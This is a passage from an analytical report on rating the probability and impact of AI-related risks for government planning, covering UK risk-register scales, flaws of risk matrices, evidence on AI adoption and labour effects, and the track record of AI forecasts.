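Anchors like these let officials compare a heatwave with a bank failure. A document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) shows that officials also sent every department the same spreadsheet and guidance, and had expert groups check for consistency. The 2026 edition seems to have kept the bands. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a "moderate" cyberattack as one that causes up to 200 deaths and costs hundreds of millions of pounds.

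Anyone copying the table should fix its inconsistent weighting of deaths against costs. Deaths rise about fivefold from each level to the next, but costs rise tenfold. The border between levels 1 and 2 is 8 deaths or £10 million, which equates one death with £1.25 million. The border between levels 4 and 5 is 1,000 deaths or £10 billion, which equates one death with £10 million. The financial loss treated as equal to one death is therefore eight times as large at the top border as at the bottom one.

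The seven scores also have to be combined into one. In 2015 officials averaged five scores, according to the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*. The most severe consequences now drive the overall score, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Suppose one event scores 5 for essential services and 1 on the other six dimensions, and another scores 3 on all seven. Averaging ranks the second event higher (3 against 1.6), while using the worst score ranks the first higher (5 against 3). The newer rule suits events that are devastating in one respect. In 2026, for example, officials raised a failure of the water supply to level 5 after finding that it would disrupt essential services much more than they had thought.

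The scale below is an example for rating AI claims in a country the size of the UK. Every column grows tenfold per level, so the exchange rates between columns stay fixed. One death counts as much as £2 million, and one person who loses a job or needs hospital treatment counts as much as £10,000. These rates are value judgements, and a ministry that prefers different ones should write them down.

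| Level | People who lose a job or need hospital treatment | Deaths | Cost in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 1,000 | Up to 5 | Up to £10 million |
| 2 | Up to 10,000 | Up to 50 | Up to £100 million |
| 3 | Up to 100,000 | Up to 500 | Up to £1 billion |
| 4 | Up to 1 million | Up to 5,000 | Up to £10 billion |
| 5 | More | More | More |

A claim takes the highest level it reaches in any column. The rater then notes how long the harm would take to undo and how quickly it would peak. A simple rule is to raise the level by one if nobody could undo the harm within ten years, or if it would peak before anyone could respond. For example, AI-assisted fraud that costs households £300 million a year would be level 3 if banks could stop it by changing how they confirm payments. It would become level 4 if the criminals used a model with public weights and the banks had no defence, because nobody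 can recall the model.

The probability and the impact must describe the same event. The UK register does this by estimating the likelihood of the worst-case scenario itself. This is easy to get wrong with AI. In the earlier example, there is a 60% chance that somebody publishes the weights of a very large model. If there is a 1% chance that this leads to an attack costing £10 billion, the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.01 × £10 billion, or £60 million. A rater who multiplies the 60% by the £10 billion gets £6 billion, which is a hundred times too high.

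The UK government doesn't score AI in the register. It classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* argues that probabilistic impact assessments work less well for chronic risks because these risks are systemic and enduring. The government's analysts instead gathered evidence, ran workshops on possible futures and mapped which risks make one another worse, much as Policy Horizons Canada did with its disruptions. This is a fair objection to rating "the impact of AI", which has no date or clear limits, but a narrow claim with a deadline can still have an impact level.

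### Impact on whom?

The UK register scores harm, mostly within the UK. Departments also describe which vulnerable groups would suffer most, but don't score this. For AI, the scores leave out a lot, because the same development often helps some people and hurts others.

Suppose an AI system costs 100,000 clerks £10,000 each and saves 10 million customers £200 each. The clerks lose £1 billion and the customers gain £2 billion. On the illustrative scale, the harm is level 3 and the benefit level 4. An entry that reported only the net gain of £1 billion would omit the clerks' loss, which a minister for employment needs to know about. The entry should therefore rate the harm and the benefit separately and name the group affected by each.

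The size of the group matters too. Losing 1,000 jobs affects 0.003% of workers in a country with 30 million workers, but 5% in a town with 20,000, so a local council needs lower thresholds than a national ministry. People also differ in how well they can recover from the same loss. Brookings describes research by Manning and Aguirre (2026) on which groups and places are most exposed to AI and which could adapt if jobs disappeared.

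Raters tend to neglect benefits because most of these scales come from emergency planning. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* partly corrects for this. It advises workshop groups to ask about the upside whenever the discussion turns too gloomy, and one of its five types of response is "exploit", meaning to take advantage of a change. Benefits need to be rated as strictly as harms, with a date, a group and evidence that somebody has received them.

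### What the evidence on AI's effects supports

#### Adoption

The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to within six months. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, split into six groups that each receive the survey every 12 weeks for a year. Only about 10% responded during the study, so the results could be off if AI users were more or less likely than other firms to respond.

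The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, about 40% in the information sector and 14% in retail. Firms' expectations have been decent short-term forecasts. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and about 9% were using it by the end of June.

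The measured rate of AI use depends heavily on the survey question. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any business function". With the old wording, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated an employment-weighted rate of 11% and described adoption as stalling. With the new wording, the employment-weighted rate for November to January was 32%, according to the full working paper by Bonney and colleagues. Firms can't have tripled their use of AI in a few weeks, so most of the difference must come from the wording.

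Adoption figures also depend on who is surveyed. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms had adopted AI and about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in late 2025. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (Tribune, 2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small businesses. All of them were alumni of the bank's own training programme, so the 86% isn't representative of small firms.

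Adoption figures alone can't support an impact rating, because a firm that drafts one advertisement a week with AI counts the same as one that has rebuilt its accounts department around it. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms using AI did so in only one to three business functions, and that 66% said it helped with tasks without replacing any or creating new ones. In the Goldman Sachs survey, only 15% of all businesses had fully integrated AI into their core operations. Among the businesses using AI, 84% reported no change in their workforce, 6% had cut staff and 5% had added some.

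#### Young workers

The most closely watched evidence on jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses data from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms. The paper follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could take over, and compares employment by age.

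Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms studied rose by about 6%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks.

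The 19% is a gap between the exposed and less exposed groups, not the share of jobs lost. If a graduate who would have become a junior programmer takes a hospital job instead, the exposed group shrinks by one and the less exposed group grows by one, so that person counts twice toward the gap even though total employment is unchanged. Employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds in the data was only about 2% lower than in November 2022, though employment in every older age group had grown.

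Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. They acknowledge that some of the gap opened before ChatGPT, that it shrinks when they account for education, and that it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. ADP's sample also overrepresents large firms and jobs with high exposure to AI.

According to *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), Lambert and Schindler found that the apparent effect of AI becomes much weaker in some settings once they account for remote work, while neither Fairlie and Wu nor the OECD found a distinct drop in junior hiring or rise in unemployment after language models arrived. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their result holds when they control for remote work. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) says that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the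 US and the UK. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no clear link between AI and total employment.

A rater could reasonably rate the impact on all workers so far as low, with medium confidence, and the impact on young people entering exposed occupations as higher, with low confidence. The disagreement is mainly about the cause, so predicting the size of the gap in 2028 is safer than predicting how many jobs AI will have destroyed.

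#### Software

Software developers were early users of AI, so its effects should appear first in their output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). These figures fit the earlier example of a project in which coding is only part of the work. If coding makes up about 36% of the work, writing code 2.8 times as fast raises releases by 30%, provided everything else takes as long as before.

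An impact rating should use the last measured step, which here is downloads, because it comes closest to what users gain. Starting from the 180% would overstate the benefit several times over. Downloads might miss some of the benefit, though, since better versions of existing programs could help users without being downloaded more.

#### Laboratory novices

Many people worry that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 could use leading AI models and the internet, while the other 76 could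 use only the internet.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with AI (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Participants with AI generally got further through the steps, but the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

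With nine completions, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that AI didn't help. The upper end of the pooled interval is more useful because it suggests these models didn't help novices much more than 2.6-fold on such tasks. The trial covers only models from mid-2025, and stronger ones have come out since. Its results are evidence about the probability of an attack, not its impact. If a novice's chance of completing some step was 5%, a 1.4-fold gain would raise it to 7%, but a successful attack would still harm the same number of people.

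#### Why effects lag behind ability

Each of these studies found a smaller effect than test scores would suggest. People have to adopt a tool and reorganise work around it before output rises. Employers who need fewer juniors often wait for people to leave and hire fewer replacements, so employment adjusts over years. Some skills, such as handling cells without contaminating them, take practice that a written answer can't replace. Measurement adds a further delay, as when Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after their trial ended.

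An entry therefore needs one date for the ability and a later one for the effect. How much later depends on the effect. A bank may need years for its lawyers and regulators to approve a new system, but a fraudster can start using a new model the day it is released.

### The risk matrix and its critics

Once every item has a probability and an impact, the usual next step is to plot the items on a risk matrix, a grid with probability bands along one side and impact bands along the other. Many organisations then multiply the two band numbers and rank items by the result. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that organisations use such matrices widely but that little research has tested whether they improve decisions.

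Suppose both scales run from 0 to 100 and have five bands, each 20 points wide:

| | Probability | Probability band | Impact | Impact band | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.21 | 2 | 61 | 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0.21 × 61 = 12.8 |
| Item B | 0.39 | 2 | 59 | 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.39 × 59 = 23.0 |

The matrix ranks A first, though B's expected loss is almost twice as large. This is because the two-point difference in impact happens to cross a border between bands, while the 18-point difference in probability doesn't. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this risk inversion and illustrates it with Cox's example about fuel leaks.

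A matrix can even do worse than chance. Suppose all the items on a list lie on a straight line between A and B, with the more probable items slightly less harmful. Every item with an impact above 60 scores 8 and every item below it scores 6, but the expected loss rises steadily towards B, the less harmful end. Whenever the matrix ranks one of these items above another, it therefore gets the order wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. Lists of AI trends may well contain such groups, because everyday harms tend to be likelier and milder than disasters.

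A risk matrix also can't give an improbable catastrophe the highest priority if it follows one condition of Cox's theorem. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that, under this condition, everything in the top colour must be a bigger risk than anything in the bottom colour. The cell for a probability below 20% and an impact above 80 includes almost impossible events, whose expected loss is close to zero, so it can't have the top colour.

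The UK register's bands avoid some of this, because each likelihood band is about five times the one before, and so is each band for deaths. But multiplying band numbers on scales like these is a mistake. The band numbers work like logarithms, so adding them corresponds to multiplying probability by deaths. For example, a 0.1% chance of 2,500 deaths and a 2.5% chance of 100 deaths both have an expected toll of 2.5 deaths. Adding the band numbers gives 6 for both (1 + 5 and 3 + 3), while multiplying them gives 5 for the first and 9 for the second.

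The register's likelihood bands also don't suit most AI claims. The top band starts at 25% because every risk in the register is fairly unlikely, so an AI claim with a 30% chance would fall in the same band as one with a 95% chance.

Talbot (2018), who works in risk management, defends matrices. He argues that they keep workshops on track, show complicated information at a glance and prompt useful discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. He also objects that critics test poorly defined matrices without the information that goes into them, which doesn't reflect real use. He accepts most of Cox's findings within their scope.

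His reply has some force. An item in a higher band than another on both scales is more probable and more harmful, so the matrix ranks that pair correctly. It is also a reasonable way to display a list in a meeting. But the discussion and consistency come from people writing down their evidence and arguing about it, which they can do without the grid. The group in the example already had 0.21 and 0.39, and putting them in the same band discarded the most useful difference between the items. Wolters Kluwer, whose page promotes a different method, adds that a team debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 could better spend the time checking whether its safeguards work.

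### Alternatives to the matrix

The table applies the usual methods to four invented claims. Each score is a 20-point probability band multiplied by the impact level from the illustrative scale. "Time left" is the time before the effect could begin.

| Claim | Probability | Loss if true | Score | Expected loss | Time left | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with cloned voices doubles | 85% | £200 million | 5 × 3 = 15 | £170 million | 6 months | 3 months |
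| AI agents flood a licensing office with applications | 90% | £50 million | 5 × 2 = 10 | £45 million | 6 months | 24 months |
| Entry-level office hiring falls by a fifth | 35% | £3 billion | 2 × 4 = 8 | £1,050 million | 24 months | 36 months |
| An AI-assisted attack cuts off a region's water for weeks | 2% | £40 billion | 1 × 5 = 5 | £800 million | 12 months | 18 months |

Ranked by expected loss, the hiring claim comes first, followed by the attack, the fraud and the licensing problem. The matrix puts the fraud and the licensing problem at the top. Expected loss keeps the actual numbers, and planners can compare it with the cost of prevention. Each input should be a range. If the probability that hiring falls is between 20% and 50% and the loss is between £1 billion and £6 billion, the expected loss is between £200 million and £3 billion. The fraud might range from about £110 million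 to £285 million, and the licensing problem from about £25 million to £75 million. Fraud clearly belongs above licensing, and hiring probably belongs above fraud. Items whose ranges largely overlap should share a rank.

The attack has by far the widest range of expected loss, from £20 million (a 0.2% chance of losing £10 billion) to £4 billion (a 5% chance of losing £80 billion). It could rank first or last depending on its probability, for which nobody has good data. A 2% chance of losing £40 billion also has the same expected loss as a certain loss of £800 million. A government can budget for a certain £800 million loss, but losing £40 billion could overwhelm its hospitals and finances.

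Level 5 items are better put on a separate list if experts can describe a credible way for them to happen, whatever their exact probability. For each item, planners then ask which safeguards would prevent it or limit the damage, whether anyone has tested them, and which signal would show that the danger had grown. The experts' description has to name the steps an attacker or a failing system would go through, so that a specialist can say which step is unlikely. Without this requirement, a group could keep adding imagined dangers to the list.

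Ranking by time serves a different purpose, which is to decide what to start first. The licensing office needs 24 months to prepare and has six, a shortfall of 18 months. Preparations are 12 months short for hiring and six months short for the attack, while the banks have three months to spare. When the date of a development is uncertain, planners should count the time left to an early date, not the median one. If a measure is worth its cost at a probability of 20% or more, its deadline is the date by which the probability of the claim reaches 20%. Waiting for 50% would mean starting too late in many cases where the measure was worth taking. The type of measure that appliedAI calls "no regret" can start at once.

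The method ignores size, however, so it puts a £45 million problem at the licensing office ahead of the loss of many people's first jobs. It works best for ordering items after expected loss or the list of catastrophes has shown which are worth preparing for.

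## How accurate have forecasts of AI trends been?

An expected loss is only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it, and AI forecasters have a short track record. Most of their scored forecasts looked one to three years ahead, and in several cases the forecasters did the scoring themselves.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast eleven AI developments for the end of 2025. The 421 respondents were self-selected, recruited mainly through posts on X and AI Digest's newsletter. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project (the group behind AI 2027), describes the respondents as fairly junior. About 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than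 human workers, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

Respondents could add a range they were 80% sure would contain the outcome, and somewhat over a third did. The last column of the table shows the share of those ranges that contained the outcome.

| Question | Level at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges that contained it |
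|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
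| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The forecasters did best on benchmarks, but the near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and around 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, so the errors nearly cancelled. The RE-Bench outcome comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, which would mean the median forecast was too low.

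Some respondents did not extrapolate the existing trend on Cybench, noting that the tasks were hard. Others expected AI companies to hide high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected scores to rise quickly to a ceiling of about 90%. They didn't, which puzzled Epoch's analyst. He estimated that 5–10% of the questions were faulty and doubted that this explained the shortfall. OpenAI's later audit found a higher rate, so faulty tests may explain part of it.

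The largest miss was on revenue. The survey's $4.7 billion baseline used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but by December the three companies' combined rate was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implies growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct baseline. Revenue grew about 4.8 times, so in proportional terms the outdated baseline accounts for roughly half of the miss and faster growth than forecast accounts for the rest. Some respondents may also have confused the annualised rate (December's revenue times twelve) with the total for the year, but Epoch AI found only two of 33 written explanations that clearly did so.

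However, respondents overestimated public concern about AI. Some expected job losses and safety worries to push AI up the list of national problems. Many seem to have picked a round number such as 1% or 2%. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters predict real-world effects less accurately partly because they have less good data to extrapolate from.

Across all seven questions, 702 of the 906 ranges (77%) contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%, but the respondents' ranges for revenue were much too narrow.

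AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, how much AI speeds up research, and public opinion. The survey closed on 25 January, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, and nobody can fully score the forecasts until the year is over.

### Scoring a probability

The survey's other four questions asked for probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for a type of danger. The usual way to mark such answers is the Brier score, which Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, define as

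(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a confident, wrong one scores 1. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity level from low to medium, and it did, so the score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. The median for chemical, biological and nuclear risks rising from medium to high was 30%. That happened too, and scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. The average of the two is 0.325. Anyone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

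Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100%, it is 0.30.

The median forecast also included a 65% chance of a rise in the level for model autonomy, which happened. The persuasion question can't be scored because OpenAI abolished that category. On the other three questions, the median's Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much AI could help non-experts make biological weapons. But OpenAI's classification settled that question, and the randomised trial with laboratory novices found no clear overall benefit from mid-2025 models. The respondents may have misjudged how OpenAI would classify its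 models more than how much AI could help.

Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. Paleka and colleagues show that a forecaster who always states the correct long-run frequency b can expect a score of b × (1 − b). That is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen one time in twenty, so a list full of rare events makes forecasters look skilled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 0.101 for the AI model GPT-4.5. Those two scores can be compared with each other because they come from the same benchmark, but not with the 0.26 above.

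### Why one good year proves little

The answers to questions about a single year often depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 answering many questions about American politics in 2025. If she assumes that one candidate will win and answers every question accordingly, she has about an even chance of an excellent score. A more careful forecaster who averages over both outcomes will probably score worse than one who guessed the winner correctly. One contest winner admitted that he had chosen his answers to maximise his chance of winning, even though this made each answer less accurate.

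In the AI Digest survey, the shared cause was how well reasoning models would work. If half of the 421 respondents had predicted a fast year for AI and half a slow one, all without any real insight, about 210 of them would look skilled on most benchmarks after a fast year. With an average correlation of 0.5 between questions, the formula for overlapping indicators implies that the ten settled questions provide less evidence than two independent ones.

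Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, finished third. In her review on Planned Obsolescence, she writes that her forecasts were too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath and that she expected $17 billion of revenue. Revenue was the most surprising question, and she missed it by almost a factor of two, but she still finished near the top because nearly everyone else missed it as well.

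Repeated forecasting tournaments over separate periods would provide better evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, giving more weight to forecasters who do well. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, already runs a tournament that compares AI systems with its human community.

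### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament on threats to humanity that the institute held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in the relevant fields. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The table uses figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* to show the probability each group had given to what actually happened in AI.

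| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A single misjudgement about how quickly language models would improve could explain all four rows. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

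*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the forecasting contests that AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated benchmark scores. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers had adjusted their forecasts, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025, and the underestimates have continued. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test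 had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the earlier leaders had solved one each, three in total. The forecast was far too low, but a miss of about three problems is weak evidence of a leap in general ability.

The panel's forecasts of METR's task horizon had a similar problem. In spring 2026 the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median end-of-year forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

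The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling time of about seven months. This is slightly slower than METR's fit to all its data since 2019 and less than half as fast as its fit since 2024. The same experts expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, while superforecasters expected it in 2028 and the public in 2037. Even at seven months per doubling, it would arrive in autumn 2027, so the experts were expecting a sharp slowdown that METR's figures gave no sign of.

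### Grading AI 2027

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, concludes that measurable quantities moved at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted.

- SWE-bench Verified: AI 2027 had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- Revenue: OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted.
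- Valuation: a company worth $500 billion appeared in October 2025, not June.
- Task horizon: growth at 80% success was 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' model, but only 0.66 times that of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

The 65% depends on how the authors combine the results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so they averaged by category to stop those from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The lowest score, 17%, was for "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up AI software research. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders attributes this mostly to the team having lowered its estimate of uplift at the starting date, and only partly to slow growth. AI 2027 also described faster progress than its authors' median forecast, so a 65% pace doesn't mean that they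 were wrong by 35%.

The assessment then uses this pace to move the scenario's dates. AI 2027, published in April 2025, described AI improving from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. January 2027 was 21 months away, which becomes 32 months at 65% speed, so the start moves to December 2027 and the end to mid-2029. The range becomes mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. This method assumes that the sequence of events is right and only the speed is wrong, which the 2025 results can't test.

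The AI Futures Project's timelines lengthened during 2025 and shortened again within months. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the shortening to faster progress in coding agents than the project had expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by August the project preferred to extrapolate uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up coding. It fits a doubling time to the uplift minus one, so going from 1.4 to 1.8 counts as one doubling. This avoids guessing which task horizon would amount to automated coding. But the estimate needs a reliable starting value, and the project's uplift forecast for 2025 scored poorly because the starting value was revised.

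### Dates for general AI

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) have no outcomes to score, and a change in the median from one survey to the next shows only that opinions have changed. Respondents were also answering different questions. The median AI Digest respondent gave 2030 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The institute counts AGI as having arrived when most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

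Asking people to predict what a panel will conclude can also cause confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute misreported answers to another question of this type, on scenarios for AI progress, and corrected them after readers found the error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Someone may expect 25% of a panel to call progress "rapid" and also think it almost impossible that most of the panel will, so the 25% isn't a probability of rapid progress.

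A good short-term forecasting record doesn't yet help to choose between predicted dates for human-level AI. Among the AI Digest respondents, those who expected it after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it earlier, though the difference could be chance. So although the respondents as a group were about right on benchmarks, that isn't good evidence for what the AI Futures Project calls a naive reading, that human-level AI is on track for 2030. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

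### When trends beat judgement

In that tournament, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a lot, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the first rule, and it did not beat the second. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, but "nothing will change" would have been a terrible forecast for AI benchmarks.

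In several cases, AI forecasters would have done better by extrapolating from past data. Public concern about technology had hardly moved, and a forecast that left it at 0.4% would have missed by about 0.2 percentage points, while the median respondent missed by 1.4. Respondents who ignored the trend on Cybench forecast too low, as did the panel that expected growth in task horizons to slow. *2025 in AI predictions*, an online scorecard, shows that bold individual predictions with no data series behind them also did badly.

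Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. The scorecard rates this prediction mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. None did, so his forecast has a Brier score of 0.36.

Trend-following failed when growth itself sped up, as with revenue, and when a score neared its ceiling, as on SWE-bench Verified. It also failed when forecasters extended the wrong data series. Cotra's earlier "biological anchors" forecast estimated when developers could afford enough computation for human-level AI. According to Scott Alexander's retrospective, quoted in a comment on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on spending and the price of computation, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was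 about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to a 3.7-fold gain and a 243-fold gain. Her 30% estimate came mainly from progress on AlexNet, an old image-recognition task on which most of the easy gains had already happened.

The essay *Situational Awareness* extrapolated trends to AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to grade. The wrong prediction, that open-source models would fade, was a judgement about competition rather than an extrapolated trend.

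Forecasters also overreact to a single striking result. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% task horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours by December. If the reported 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra holds, her January range was more accurate than her February correction. FrontierMath forecasts similarly went from too low to too high after o3.

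Her revenue forecast for 2026 shows how easy it is to get a baseline or a multiple wrong. She expects $110 billion and calls this roughly a fivefold increase on $30.5 billion, but it is a 3.6-fold increase. A fivefold increase would be about $150 billion.

### How wide the ranges should be

For a quantity that grows exponentially, a reasonable 80% range for one year ahead runs from a third of the median to three times the median. The random-walk calculation gave almost the same width for the task horizon. For the survey's $16 billion forecast, this gives a range of $5 billion to $48 billion, which contains the $30.4 billion outcome. A range from half to double the forecast would have only just contained it. For Cotra's 24-hour forecast, the corresponding 60% range is about 12 to 49 hours, somewhat wider than her 15 to 40.

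For benchmark percentages, forecasters can divide and multiply the odds by three instead:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 71–96% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 35–83% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 33–82% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 18–67% | 40.7% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 14% | 5–33% | At least 33% |

Four of the five outcomes fall inside their ranges. The fifth, five problems out of 15, falls just outside. The factor of three comes from these same results, so the table illustrates the rule but does not test it. The outcomes also share a cause, so a year in which progress stalled or jumped could put most of them outside their ranges at once. Forecasts for two or three years ahead need even wider ranges. In 2022, superforecasters gave an average probability of under 10% to the AI results that arrived within three years.

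## What does a finished, cited entry look like?

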